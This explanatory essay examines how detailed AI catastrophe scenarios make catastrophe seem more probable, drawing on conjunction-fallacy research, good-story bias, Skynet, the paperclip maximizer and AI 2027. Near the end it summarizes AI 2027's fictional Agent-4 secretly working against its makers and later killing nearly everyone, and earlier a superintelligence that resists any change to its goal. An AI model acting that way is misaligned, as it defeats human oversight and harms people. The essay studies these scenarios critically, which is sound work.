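# Detailed AI catastrophe scenarios and how likely they make catastrophe seem

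## How added detail makes a story seem more likely

A scenario describes how the future might unfold as a linked series of specific events. Scenarios of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) include films about killer robots, a thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and AI 2027, a month-by-month account of the near future published in 2025. Many people know about the danger mostly from such stories, which help shape their risk estimate, the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Depending on the writer, "catastrophe" can mean human extinction, a very large number of deaths, or a permanent loss of human control. Psychologists began studying how stories affect such estimates in the 1970s, well before AI risk became a public topic, so most of the evidence concerns elections, earthquakes and Cold War diplomacy.

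The statement "AI causes a catastrophe before 2040" is more probable than a detailed story in which a company hands its research over to an AI system in the spring of 2031, the system copies itself to servers the company does not control, and that autumn it shuts down the power grids of three continents and millions of people die. Whenever the detailed story comes true, the short statement does too. The short statement also comes true in many other futures, such as those where the year is 2034, the weapon is a virus, or no AI system escapes and people simply hand over too much control. The detailed story may well feel more like something that could happen, though, because it describes how the catastrophe would happen.

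How much the added detail weakens a scenario depends on what its author is claiming. One author may mean that this exact sequence will happen, including the season and the power grids. Another may mean that something of this kind will happen: in some year, by some means, an AI system will escape its owners' control and do enormous harm. A third may mean only that the present could lead to catastrophe without anything impossible happening. The same few lines can be a very poor forecast of an exact sequence, a fair guess about a kind of event, and a good demonstration that a path exists. A wrong date makes the first claim false but doesn't affect the other two. A reader can accept the third claim and still think catastrophe very unlikely, just as any lottery ticket could win a fortune but almost certainly won't.

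People who write scenarios for a living know about the tension between likelihood and believability. Drawing on his own practice, the futurist Jamais Cascio (2011) wrote in *The Foresight Paradox* that the more certain and detailed a forecast is, the more readily people accept it and the less likely it is to happen. The lower likelihood follows from a theorem of probability, but the claim that people accept such forecasts more readily is psychological and needs experiments to test it.

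### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is the theorem that "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called it perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). The rule holds because every case in which both A and B happen is also a case in which A happens, whether or not the two are related.

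The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A alone, often because B seems to explain A. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. People also made this mistake in subjects they knew well. When practising physicians ranked the symptoms a patient was likely to have, they put a rare symptom plus a typical one above the rare symptom alone 91% of the time, on average.

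The conjunction rule sets only an upper limit on the probability of a chain of events. Finding the actual probability requires multiplication, and the result falls faster than most people expect as steps are added. Suppose a scenario has seven independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all seven happen is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. With ten steps it is about 35%, and with twenty about 12%.

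The result is very different for a disjunctive event, which can happen in any of several ways. If there are seven independent routes to a catastrophe and each has only a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. A plan with seven independent steps that each have a 10% chance of going wrong has the same 52% chance of failing, because a single failed step is enough, and so a 48% chance of succeeding. Someone who thinks many things must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen will therefore calculate a low probability of catastrophe, while someone who thinks many things must go right to prevent one will use the same arithmetic and get a high probability. Neither can tell from the arithmetic which picture is correct.

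Real steps are also seldom independent. The full rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), and in a longer chain each probability has to be conditional on all the steps before it. If two steps each have a 50% chance on their own and are independent, both happen 25% of the time. If the second happens in nine out of ten of the cases where the first does, both happen 45% of the time. Such dependence is plausible for AI, because a company that has overlooked one warning sign will probably overlook the next. For the seven steps at 90%, dependence can put the probability of the whole chain anywhere from 30% to 90%. It cannot go below 30%, because the chance that at least one step fails is at most seven times 10%, and it cannot go above 90%, because a chain is never more likely than any one of its steps. For the seven routes at 10%, the chance that at least one happens ranges from 10%, if they all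 happen together or not at all, to 70%, if no two can happen together. Multiplying the bare probabilities of a scenario's steps as though they were independent can therefore give a badly wrong answer, and if the steps make one another more likely, the answer will be too low. But even with dependence, an extra step can never raise the probability of the chain.

### The simulation heuristic

Extra steps can only lower a story's probability, but they often make it seem more likely. Kahneman and Tversky (1981) offered an explanation in *The Simulation Heuristic*, a short report for the US Office of Naval Research. They had earlier described the availability heuristic, which is judging how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This works to some extent for divorces or heart attacks, but when an event has no past examples to recall, people have to imagine how it could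 happen. The simulation heuristic is judging how likely an outcome is by how easily one can imagine events leading to it.

Roughly, a person starts with a mental model of the world, either as it is or with one thing changed, and runs it forward. Sometimes the end is open, as when someone wonders how two friends will get on at their first meeting. Sometimes the person fixes the end in advance and looks for a way to reach it; the report's example was American armed intervention to secure the oilfields of Saudi Arabia. The person then notices how easily the model reached that end and takes the ease as a measure of how likely the real world is to reach it. Someone who has just read a story in which AI causes a catastrophe already has a completed run to draw on when asking whether it will.

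Kahneman and Tversky had some preliminary evidence about what makes an alternative outcome easy to imagine. They told students about two travellers who each reached the airport 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. One man's flight had left on time, and the other's had left late, just five minutes before he arrived. Both men had expected to miss their flights, and both had lost the same thing, yet 96% of the students said that the second man would be more upset, presumably because he could easily picture himself catching the plane. In another study, students read about a man who died when a truck hit his car at a junction, and completed the sentence "If only..." on behalf of his family. When the story had him taking an unusual route home, 33 of the completions changed the route; when it had him leaving work early by his usual route, only 8 did. No student in either group pointed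 out that arriving at the junction two or three seconds earlier or later would have saved him. People undid the accident by removing something unusual, which Kahneman and Tversky called a "downhill" change, as opposed to an "uphill" change, which adds something unlikely.

On this account, a good scenario leads from the present to its ending without any very unlikely step. Kahneman and Tversky added that a scenario's plausibility seems to depend much more on its least plausible step than on the number of steps, though they based this only on "informal observations". If they are right, a story made of twenty steps, each 90% likely, feels about as plausible as a story made of two, even though the stories' probabilities are 12% and 81% if the steps are independent. A writer who fills a gap in a story with a reasonable intermediate event makes the least plausible step more plausible but the whole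 story less probable. Kahneman and Tversky thought the effect would be greatest when the route to the ending is not obvious, because the intermediate steps then raise the probability that people give to the ending.

Kahneman and Tversky also predicted two biases, though they noted that research on both was lacking. The first is a bias towards dramatic turning points. Storytellers tend to mention the events that change the course of things, so outcomes that arrive gradually will seem less likely than they are. In the case of AI, this would favour scenarios in which power is seized suddenly over those in which people gradually cease to matter over decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later described a closely related bias, which he called good-story bias. The second bias favours outcomes that have one plausible route over outcomes that have many unlikely ones. Kahneman and Tversky were thinking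 mainly of planning, where people are too optimistic because a plan gives them one plausible route to success, while failure can come from any of many small surprises.

The prediction about routes implies that people will give too much weight to a catastrophe with a well-told route and too little to the many catastrophes that nobody has written up. These errors push their estimate of the total risk in opposite directions, so detailed stories do not necessarily make people overrate AI catastrophe overall.

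### What happened when forecasters judged a story

Tversky and Kahneman tested whether added detail makes a forecast seem more likely. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A separate group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean, an average that suits estimates differing by factors of ten, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and more than three times as high, 0.47%, for the suspension plus the invasion, even though the combination requires more to happen.

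A few months earlier, 245 students at the University of British Columbia had done a similar exercise. Half estimated a 2.2% chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America in 1983 that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other half estimated a 3.1% chance of an earthquake in California that would cause a flood and drown more than 1,000 people, although a California earthquake is only one possible cause of such a flood.

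The size of the effect seems to depend on whether the added event is something people would not have thought of themselves. The Istanbul forecasters gave a probability of 0.22% to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices. The gap is narrower than for Poland, and Tversky and Kahneman guessed that anyone who hears of a large fall in consumption thinks of prices unprompted. In another problem, students read about Mr P., a mild and secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the probability of several things that a police investigation might conclude. Some students' lists included "Mr. P. killed one of his employees", while others' said that he had killed an employee to prevent him from talking to the police. Students ranked the killing with a motive as more probable on average (2.90 against 3.17, where lower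 means more probable), though he could just as well have killed for revenge or in self-defence. From this and similar problems, Tversky and Kahneman concluded that adding a motive has this effect when it would explain the act, seems fairly likely in itself, and does not come to mind immediately.

Added detail makes a story seem more likely mainly when people see a causal link between its parts. In another problem, 58% of respondents thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29% when the question was about one man's age and an unrelated man's heart attack.

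These experiments show that the two groups' answers cannot both be right, but not which group is wrong. The Istanbul forecasters who read about Poland may have overestimated the danger, or their colleagues, who had no particular crisis in mind, may have underestimated it. If their colleagues underestimated it, the scenario helped its readers by reminding them of a real way in which relations could break down. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities. They also warned that they had designed their problems to produce errors, so the results are weak evidence of how common such errors are in ordinary life.

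### Imagining without learning anything

Imagining an event can make it seem more likely even when the story contains no new information. Before the 1976 presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. The students already knew that both results were possible and how they would come about, but those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory. Another 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had just been champions. According to Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, the team was from the students' own university, Pittsburgh. Those who imagined a good season thought the team more likely to be invited to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups'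 predictions of its win-loss record did not differ. In both experiments, some students also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, which had no additional effect.

So the effect is real but inconsistent, and because Carroll compared two groups who had each imagined something, we can't tell which group's estimates changed. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012) lists half a dozen studies that found much the same with other events. In one, people who imagined being arrested for a crime came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Imagining an event can also make it seem less likely, depending on how easy it is to picture, as the simulation heuristic would lead us to expect. A story that readers struggle to picture may therefore persuade them that the event will never happen.

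Koehler reviewed this literature in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) and proposed a slightly different mechanism. To imagine or explain an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while and see how well it accounts for the evidence. Meanwhile, they pay less attention to the alternatives, and some of the confidence they gain in the outcome remains afterward. If Koehler is right, almost any task that makes people suppose a hypothesis is true will strengthen their belief in it, whether or not it involves a gripping plot.

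### Did people answer a different question?

The forecasters in Istanbul may not have made a mistake about probability. Perhaps they read "an invasion of Poland and a break in relations" as "if Russia invades Poland, how likely is a break?" The answer to that conditional question can correctly be higher than the probability of a break on its own. Readers of an AI scenario could easily do the same. If each step seems to follow naturally from the one before, they may report how convincing the links are and forget to ask whether the first step will happen.

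Tversky and Kahneman used the heart-attack problem to test whether people rate a combination as more likely than one of its parts because they misread the question as a conditional one. They asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. In this version, 65% of the students gave the combination the higher figure, and their average estimate for it was 45%. Tversky and Kahneman then asked a new group what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and the average answer was 59%. Because 45% is well below 59%, the students who committed the fallacy were not, as a group, simply answering the conditional question. Some of them could still have misread it, since this compares only averages. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the conditional figure acts as an anchor that raises the estimate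 for the combination.

Through the 1990s, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer raised a more radical objection, which Collins describes in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Gigerenzer argued that the mind is built to handle frequencies, and that the fallacy largely disappears when people are asked how many of 100 people like Linda are bank tellers, and how many are bank tellers and active feminists. The effect is real, and Tversky and Kahneman had reported it themselves in 1983. When they asked students for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, the share who made the error in the heart-attack problem fell from 65% to 25%. It fell to 11% when the students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55 before they estimated the combination. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this to people being able to see that one group is part of another when they think about a count of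 individuals.

According to Collins, Gigerenzer also argued that on a strict frequency view the probability of a single event has no meaning, so no judgement about Linda can break the laws of probability. This objection applies more strongly to AI catastrophe than to Linda, because there is no set of similar worlds in which to count catastrophes. Kahneman and Tversky answered that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, whether or not either probability can be given a number, and that most people would call the opposite claim an error. That seems right, and the conjunction rule requires only this kind of comparison. Someone who refuses to give any figure for AI catastrophe can still be wrong to call a detailed scenario more likely than catastrophe in general.

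Asking for frequencies did not prevent the error when people saw only one of the two versions, and this result matters more for readers of scenarios. In a 1996 test that Collins describes, Kahneman and Tversky asked Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Among students who estimated both how many were bank tellers and how many were bank tellers and active feminists, 64% obeyed the rule. When separate groups estimated each number, the error returned. Gigerenzer replied that no individual in the separate groups had contradicted themselves. This is true, but a person who reads a detailed account of the end of the world also sees only one version, with no bare statement to compare it to.

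The dispute then narrowed to the word "and", which can mean a sum (as in "we invited friends and colleagues") or an overlap. Ralph Hertwig, an ally of Gigerenzer's, thought this ambiguity explained the remaining errors. He and Kahneman ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) reported that frequencies alone did not remove the effect. Hertwig's clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", removed it only when the other categories were taken off the questionnaire, and the two sides continued to disagree about why.

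Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, with 1,032 people in separate groups and no other categories shown. Out of 100 people like Linda, participants estimated on average that 9.9 were bank tellers and 18.8 were "bank tellers and feminists". Wording that made the meaning of "and" clearer gave 19.6, so ambiguity did not explain the difference. The same participants also judged James, a rebellious and artistic college dropout, but the effect did not appear for him. They estimated 18.4 for Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists. Adding a detail that suits the character, as "artist" suits James, evidently does not always make a description seem more likely.

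## The Terminator, the paperclip maximizer and the pull of a good story

Psychologists wrote the few-line stories in these experiments to test a theory, but most of the stories people know about AI came from screenwriters and novelists, who had to hold an audience. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) considered how this might affect people's sense of the future. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or to reduce its potential permanently and drastically.

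### Good-story bias

Bostrom supposed that people's intuitions about which futures are realistic come partly from television, films and novels. He thought this plausible because so much of what people hear about the future is fiction. Writers pick futures that make good stories, so those futures become familiar and feel real, while dull ones seem far-fetched. If so, people should suspect that they overrate dramatic futures and underrate dull ones, a tendency he called good-story bias. He asked when his readers had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without another civilisation to replace it. Such an ending may be much more probable than one in which human heroes drive off an army of robots, but it wouldn't be much fun to watch.

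Bostrom offered no data for the supposition, and later surveys support it only in part. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020), a study of public opinion in eight countries, cites one survey in which 58% of respondents got information about AI from films, television and social media. It cites another in which only 19% had seen none of several well-known AI films, though people can watch a film without relying on it. For *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues asked 1,936 American adults in March 2020 what first came to mind when they thought of AI. Only 11% mentioned science fiction, and 35 people named the Terminator films or Skynet, the films' military AI that tries to exterminate humanity. Far more said something like "robots" or "computers", though their idea of a robot may come from the cinema.

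There is less doubt that fiction favours drama. *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* points out that science fiction exists mainly to entertain, and that what suits a plot may have little to do with how real societies behave.

Bostrom wanted to correct for the influence of films by moving probability towards the existential risks that are hardest to turn into a story that sells, rather than by concluding that people should worry less about AI. He thought this might raise the total probability of existential catastrophe. One possible reason is that humans usually win in films, so a person who overestimates how likely film plots are also overestimates the chance that humans survive.

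Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a robot war that humans win, 5% to one that they lose, 1% to sudden extinction and 74% to uneventful survival. This person then decides that films have doubled their estimates for robot wars, and halves both, which frees 12.5 percentage points. The total chance of extinction rises above the original 6% if more than a fifth of those points go to sudden extinction, and falls if less than a fifth do. Uneventful survival is also a dull future and may deserve some of the points, so Bostrom was right to write only that the total would "possibly" increase. After weighing all his arguments, he thought it would be misguided to put the chance of existential disaster below 25%.

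### Treating a film as a past case

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, complained that journalists cite the Terminator films as if they were documentaries. The journalists know the films are fiction and don't treat them as prophecy, but they write as though Skynet's attack had already happened once and might well happen again. Yudkowsky called this generalization from fictional evidence and attributed it to a mixture of the availability heuristic and anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to whatever number or idea a person started from.

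In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune, asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 15 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Other experimenters found that absurd anchors work as well as sensible ones, and that people usually deny that an anchor has influenced them. To illustrate availability, Yudkowsky cited research in which people wrongly judged homicide to be a more common cause of death than diabetes or stomach cancer. Errors of this kind correlated strongly (0.85 and 0.89) with how much two newspapers over- or under-reported each cause.

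Yudkowsky suggested that a whole book or film must have a greater effect than a single number, but this is a guess. The anchors in these experiments were numbers, which a film about Skynet doesn't supply, and the newspapers were reporting real deaths. Research on fiction gives his guess some support. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, describes studies in which people who had just read a story used its facts, including false ones, to answer questions about the real world. They did so less when the story had a fantastic setting than when it had an ordinary one. By that reasoning, a sober story set at an AI company next year could contaminate people's beliefs more than a film about killer robots from the future.

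Yudkowsky thought fiction also harms debates by supplying their categories and choices. People who start from *The Terminator* will ask whether machines will come to hate us and whether we could beat them in a war, but may never ask whether a machine could do great harm without hating anyone.

Bostrom argues that people overestimate the chance of robot wars and underestimate the chance of quiet extinctions because stories contain many of the first and few of the second. Yudkowsky describes a different mistake, which is using a single story as evidence. A person can make either mistake without the other. Someone who never confuses fiction with fact may still overrate a dramatic forecast in a government report, since, as Yudkowsky noted, not every good story is presented as fiction. Bostrom's readers should shift some probability from exciting futures to boring ones, while Yudkowsky's should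 keep the story out of their reasoning altogether, which is hard to do if people can't tell when something has influenced them.

Yudkowsky also warned about comforting stories. His example was the claim that nobody needs to worry about war with nanotechnology, because a United Nations commission will develop it first and stop it from spreading until someone builds a shield that works against every attack indefinitely. Humanity could be in danger if any one of these predictions fails, but the story still sounds more reassuring than "it will probably be fine".

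Vivid threats can also lead people to build defences that are too narrow. Yudkowsky described an experiment on business students who were about to travel from the United States to Bangkok. On average, they would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for insurance on the flights both ways, and $7.44 for insurance on the entire trip. They would pay the most for the policy that covered the least, presumably because it was the easiest to picture. Similarly, he suggested, people might pay more for diplomacy to prevent one country from waging a nanotechnological war than for a defence that would work against any attacker. A government that prepared only for Skynet could spend heavily on keeping AI away from nuclear weapons and be unprepared for an AI system that caused a catastrophe in some other way.

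Yudkowsky pointed out that human extinction in the next century could have any of several causes, including one that nobody has foreseen. But a list of possible causes makes "an awkward and unpoetic-sounding prophecy", so futurists tend to pick one and tell its story.

### Paperclips and Skynet

The paperclip maximizer, the most famous story about AI catastrophe to come from a philosopher, has no villain. Bostrom (2003) introduced the machine now known by that name in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, first to show that a superintelligence, an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, need not have humanlike motives. Its only goal could be to serve humanity or to make as many paperclips as possible, and in the second case it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he explained how such a machine might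 come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goals, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. In his similar example from 2002, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it converts all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

Both examples illustrate how a harmless-sounding goal could lead to disaster if a powerful enough machine pursued it. Neither predicts that anyone will build such a machine, so the objection that nobody would build a paperclip machine doesn't refute the thought experiment. According to *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a reference entry on the thought experiment, paperclips work as the example because nobody is likely to give an AI system that goal, and because they carry little emotional weight compared with,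 say, curing cancer. The story gives no date or company and doesn't describe how the machine overcomes human resistance. It also doesn't show that the programmers' mistake is likely. That depends on how hard it is to give a machine the goals its makers intend, and on whether one machine could gain so much power, which Bostrom argued for separately. The paperclip maximizer therefore claims only that a path to catastrophe exists, which is the weakest claim a scenario can make and isn't enough to justify a high risk estimate.

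Skynet has almost all the elements of a good story that the paperclip maximizer lacks. In *Terminator 2* (1991), it becomes self-aware at 2:14 a.m. on 29 August 1997 and launches nuclear weapons at Russia. It sees humans as the enemy and sends robots to kill them, and the humans fight back. *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) calls Skynet a "charismatic" extinction threat, borrowing the sociologist Max Weber's word for leaders whom people treat as having superhuman powers. The paper compares Skynet to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public concern than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. It argues that people have a "finite pool of worry", so attention to Skynet takes away from attention to less charismatic threats such as climate change.

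Agar and Vilaça usefully distinguish intrinsic causes of worry, such as new evidence about a threat, from extrinsic ones, such as a well-acted film that offers no new evidence. Only intrinsic causes can justify more worry. They suggest that the success of ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry a little more about superintelligence, and that films account for some of the rest. But they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, so they can't show that people worry about it too much. An extrinsic cause can also move worry closer to the right level, as they accept in the case of a film about climate change. The idea that people have a finite pool of worry is doubtful too, at least for worries about AI. Huber, summarising experiments by Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues for the University of Zurich, reports that apocalyptic warnings did not make people less concerned about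 AI's present harms.

### Four futures compared

Good-story bias should affect some AI catastrophes much more than others. A war against robots has battles, heroes and a clear enemy, so the bias should lead people to overrate it, especially the version that humans win. Sudden extinction without warning, Bostrom's own example of a future that people underrate, has no plot because nobody has time to do anything. That doesn't make it likely, since many dull futures are very improbable, but readers who find it absurd should check whether they have any reason other than never having seen it in a film.

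The paperclip maximizer is a funny image and easy to remember, which would help it spread, but the story has no struggle in it and sounds silly. People may remember it and still not believe it. *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) reports on discussion groups at the University of Texas in which only one participant called doomsday scenarios like the one in *The Terminator* realistic. This person then explained that a real one would look nothing like the film and described something closer to the paperclip story, in which an AI system might destroy the world by accident while trying to "optimize some product".

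Good-story bias should make the slow loss of human influence, the subject of the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, the easiest future to overlook. People hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they no longer have much say in what happens. This involves no attack or single moment of defeat, and Kahneman and Tversky had already predicted that people would neglect changes of this kind. Bostrom's 2002 paper classed such endings as "whimpers", in which the things we value disappear gradually but irrevocably. Some fiction does cover this kind of change, such as *WALL-E*, where people have grown helpless because machines do everything for them. Yet of the fifteen films, series and games that Nader and colleagues asked about, *WALL-E* had the largest share of people calling its portrayal of AI positive (46%), probably because of its lovable robot hero.

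The survey behind these figures, which covered 1,222 Americans in 2020, is also evidence against a strong version of good-story bias. When people ticked the things they thought AI could do, 51% chose replacing human jobs and 44% chose running surveillance, while only 19% chose taking over the world. More people believed in the duller outcomes, but those were also much closer to what AI could already do in 2020, so we can't infer from this result how people would compare a robot war with a quiet extinction.

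### Do films change what people believe about AI?

The same survey offers a rough test of whether entertainment shapes beliefs about AI. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. That belief was slightly more common among people who thought entertainment portrays AI realistically (24%) than among those who did not (19%). Films may not have caused even this small gap, because someone who already fears a takeover will find *The Terminator* more realistic.

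Brewer and colleagues had better data, since they questioned 1,205 of their respondents again about six months later. The amount of science fiction people watched was related to changes in their support for AI only in combination with other habits, such as following technology news or talking about technology. The University of Delaware, where Brewer works, also reported that science fiction fans were particularly favourable to AI. This fits poorly with the idea that dark films make people afraid of AI, though people who like technology may choose to watch more science fiction.

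Experiments can help distinguish whether science fiction shapes people's views or people who already hold those views seek it out, but the available ones are small or indirect. Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young, writing for Good Authority, described a survey experiment on 1,000 Americans about weapons that choose their own targets. Calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition to them, and neither did asking people beforehand which science fiction films they had seen. That question affected only the heaviest viewers, who were already more opposed than other people. The experiment did not test the effect of watching a film.

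Appel and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing thief and his robot carer, or a comedy about time travel. Those who saw the robot film said they had a clearer idea of what such robots could do, by about one point on a five-point scale, and the difference was just as large two weeks later. They were no more willing overall to use one. A single film can evidently leave a lasting picture of a technology, but the robot in this one was friendly, and 56 students are too few to reliably detect a modest change in attitude.

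None of these studies measured how likely people thought an AI catastrophe was before and after watching a film about one. They are weak evidence that films have no large, uniform effect on attitudes to AI. Good-story bias is still roughly what Bostrom took it to be in 2002, a reasonable supposition.

### Dismissing a risk because it sounds like science fiction

Films may also make people take the danger less seriously. *A list of good heuristics that the case for AI x-risk fails*, a forum post that collects common grounds for dismissing AI risk, includes the charge that the idea came from Hollywood and not from AI researchers. This is historically wrong, because mathematicians such as Alan Turing and I. J. Good wrote about machines that might outstrip humans decades before *The Terminator* came out in 1984. Fiction raised the idea even earlier, in Karel Čapek's 1920 robot play *R.U.R.*,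 but where an idea came from doesn't settle whether it is true.

*Against the weirdness heuristic* criticises the related habit of rejecting a future simply because it sounds weird. The habit has some merit. In a forum discussion, *Current AI harms are also sci-fi*, one contributor points out that faster-than-light spacecraft, teleportation and antigravity are common in science fiction and nowhere near happening, so anyone who believes in something mainly because they met it in fiction is probably making a mistake. Another agrees that resemblance to science fiction is some evidence against a risk, but far too little to dismiss AI risk entirely.

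A danger's appearance in science fiction is strong evidence that it is imaginary only if writers use imaginary dangers much more often than real ones. Suppose that 80% of imaginary dangers have appeared in science fiction, and 60% of real ones. Someone who gave a danger a 20% chance of being real, then learned that it had appeared there, should lower that to about 16%. The adjustment will be small whenever writers draw freely on both kinds, and smaller still for anyone whose 20% already took the danger's strangeness into account.

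People who dismiss AI risk as science fiction are often judging one story. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) complains that critics attack film plots as though they were scientific hypotheses, and that some attribute those plots to researchers who have taken pains to distance themselves from them. Someone who hears "AI catastrophe", pictures Skynet and rightly finds it absurd has rejected only one very detailed scenario. The other ways AI could cause a catastrophe are still as likely as they were. Yudkowsky's complaint about fiction supplying the categories of a debate applies here too, except that in this case the film leads people to underestimate the risk.

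Either side can therefore accuse the other of being swayed by films. Yudkowsky worried that readers would use his chapter this way, and warned that learning about a bias can make people reason worse if they look for it only in those they disagree with. He cited a study by Taber and Lodge in which students read arguments about gun control and affirmative action. The politically knowledgeable students were more prone to biased reasoning, because they knew more that they could use against arguments they disliked.

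## Scenarios written as forecasts: "What 2026 Looks Like" and AI 2027

In August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a blog post about AI that described each year from 2022 to 2026. He tried to make it as realistic as he could, and unlike Skynet or the paperclip maximizer, it was meant as a forecast. Four years later, he and four co-authors used much the same method for AI 2027, which became far better known. In one of its two versions, humans go extinct.

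### A story written forwards

Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, assumed that everything in it had happened, then wrote a history of 2023, and continued in the same way. One would multiply out the probability of a chain of events in the same order, but he followed only one continuation each time. He expected the real world to depart from his story quickly.

Kokotajlo worked this way partly because most stories are written backwards. The author knows the ending and arranges events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and don't have to make a good story. Writing forwards should therefore give some protection against good-story bias, though a writer who expects a disaster can still drift towards one. Kokotajlo also thought that serious discussion of AI was too abstract, and that working through a concrete example could show the writer that something was more or less plausible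 than it had seemed. He said that he mostly learned "how little I know about the future".

The story stops in 2026, before any catastrophe. By then, rival systems of censorship and propaganda have divided an increasingly hostile internet, and hundreds of millions of people chat to AI assistants. In a later comment, Kokotajlo explained that AI took over in his unfinished draft for 2027, and that he had posted the earlier years first because he found the takeover difficult and confusing to write. He wanted this on the record because he suspected that many readers who thought advanced AI was more than 20 years away had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was going.

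He predicted that AI would play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts in 2025, and that the United States and China would fight over chips with export controls in 2024. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, both things happened in late 2022, but the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not appear. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) assessed 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong. The evaluator spent only about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The share judged right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, and technical predictions seemed to do better than predictions about society.

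That is a good record for someone writing a year before ChatGPT. But people went back to the post because it had done well, so its record probably makes the method look more reliable than it is.

### The making of AI 2027

Kokotajlo went on to work at OpenAI and then left. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, carried the story through to the end. Kokotajlo wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander, the forecaster Eli Lifland, the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. They wrote one period at a time, beginning with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a situation, and on comments from more than 100 people. Alexander then rewrote the material to make it engaging, which is relevant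 to anyone worried about good-story bias.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5, do more and more of the work of building their successors. During 2027 the systems take over the company's programming and then its research, while China races to catch up. Late that year, staff find evidence that Agent-4 is working against them, and the story splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, whose successor gains the government's trust, acquires a robot economy and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, but a small committee ends up controlling a superintelligence.

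The authors say they wrote the race ending first, without aiming at any particular outcome. They added the slowdown ending afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point. To that extent they worked backwards from a chosen outcome, which Kokotajlo had complained about in 2021, so the slowdown ending deserves less weight as a forecast.

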